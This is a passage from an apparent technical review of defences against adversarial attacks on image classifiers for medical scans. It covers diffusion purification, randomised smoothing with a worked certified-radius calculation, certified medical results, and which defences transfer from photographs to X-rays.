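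Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, are more powerful. The defence adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove it. According to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the randomness also makes reliable attacks harder to design. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), this method clearly beat earlier defences on photographs, even under attacks that took the diffusion model into account, but it was too slow for real-time use. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim considerably lowered its robust accuracy with a stronger attack.

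*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that diffusion models push unfamiliar images towards the nearest training images. This is a danger for scans because a model trained mostly on healthy lungs might remove a rare abnormality along with the noise, and the result would still look like a good X-ray.

### Randomised smoothing

Every defence so far can fail against a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that voting over noisy copies can withstand every attack within a certain distance, including one by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and the system returns the most common label. That label cannot change under any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

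R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ is the share of copies that get the top label and p₂ is the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof works because a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the votes can't change much. Suppose σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the copies split 90% to 10%. Then

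R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

A perturbation of size 0.32 could reduce the top label's share to 50%, where the guarantee ends. A perturbation half that size would leave the share at 74% or higher.

This radius allows one pixel to change by 82 grey levels. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 greyscale scan, it allows a change of only 0.32/224 per pixel, or about 0.36/255. Guaranteeing the diagnosis against a change of 1/255 at every pixel would require a radius of 0.88 and, with the same σ, agreement among about 99.98% of the noisy copies. A guarantee at 8/255 is impractical. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed, σ would have to be about 1.8, nearly twice the full range from black to white.

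The added noise can hide disease. On the 400-unit CT window for the abdomen, σ = 0.25 is 100 Hounsfield units, at least five times the usual scanner noise. Averaged over a lesion of 20 × 20 pixels, the noise falls to 5 units, so a lesion 20 units darker than the liver still stands out. Over 3 × 3 pixels, it falls only to 33 units, which is larger than the 20-unit difference and hides the lesion. Higher resolution helps because the same lesion covers more pixels, and Cohen and colleagues make the same point about photographs.

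Ordinary networks classify heavily noised images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. This form of smoothing does involve retraining, and it lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed ResNet-50 was 67% accurate on clean photographs, compared with about 76% for an undefended one. Its certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, meaning the share of images it classified correctly with a guarantee at that radius.

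Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds with 100,000 copies, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relied on a sample of the noise. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system returned no answer 12% of the time. An attacker who can't change the diagnosis may still be able to make the vote so close that the system returns no answer.

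### Certified results on medical images

Few researchers have applied these guarantees to scans. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) uses randomised smoothing for outlining organs and other structures, which is a different task from diagnosis. In *PromptSmooth* (2024), Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues apply the same method to classifiers built from three medical models that link images with text, and test them on six datasets. They keep the original network frozen and learn a few extra inputs, called prompts, that help it cope with noise, so they don't need to train a separate denoiser.

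*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) certifies the reliability of a classifier's stated confidence. If a network is 80% confident about a group of scans, about 80% of those diagnoses should be correct. The method sorts scans into bins by confidence and sets a limit on the gap between confidence and accuracy under attack. This limit is the sum of the gap on clean scans, an allowance for the small sample, and the largest change in confidence estimated from the network's gradients. The method doesn't alter the classifier, so clean accuracy stays the same.

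On eight MedMNIST datasets, the limit held for 90% to 99% of bins at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. For a ResNet-18 under PGD, it held for 95% of bins on these datasets but only 23% on three organ datasets whose test scans differed from the training scans. A proven limit should not fail this often, but this one can because it uses the gradient at each scan to approximate the whole area around it. Fillioux and colleagues also point out that their certificate doesn't cover the diagnosis, so a network could stay well calibrated while getting more scans wrong.

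### Which defences carry over from photographs

Simple image processing seems to transfer from photographs to medical images less well than adversarial training does. Xu and colleagues tried two defences designed for photographs on chest X-rays. Resizing and padding each image at random cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.2%. ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds the image, cut it to 88.3%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 95.2% on clean images. Discarding a few pixels removes little information from a photograph, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of it, but may erase a small lesion from a medical image.

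Detection may work better on scans than on photographs. Ma and colleagues report that detectors based on kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality often have an AUC below 0.80 on photographs against attacks such as FGSM. The photograph figures come from earlier studies that used other networks and datasets, so image type may not fully explain the difference. The advantage on scans also applies only against attackers who ignore the detector, whereas adversarial training has kept much of its protection on scans when the attacker had the defended network's weights.

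The guarantee from randomised smoothing carries over to medical images because the proof makes no assumptions about the images or the network, but the accuracy may not. When Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to their chest X-rays, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.8%, and AG-Sononet's fell from 93.4% to 28.2%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three diagnoses. Smoothing a network like AG-Sononet without further training would mostly certify wrong answers.
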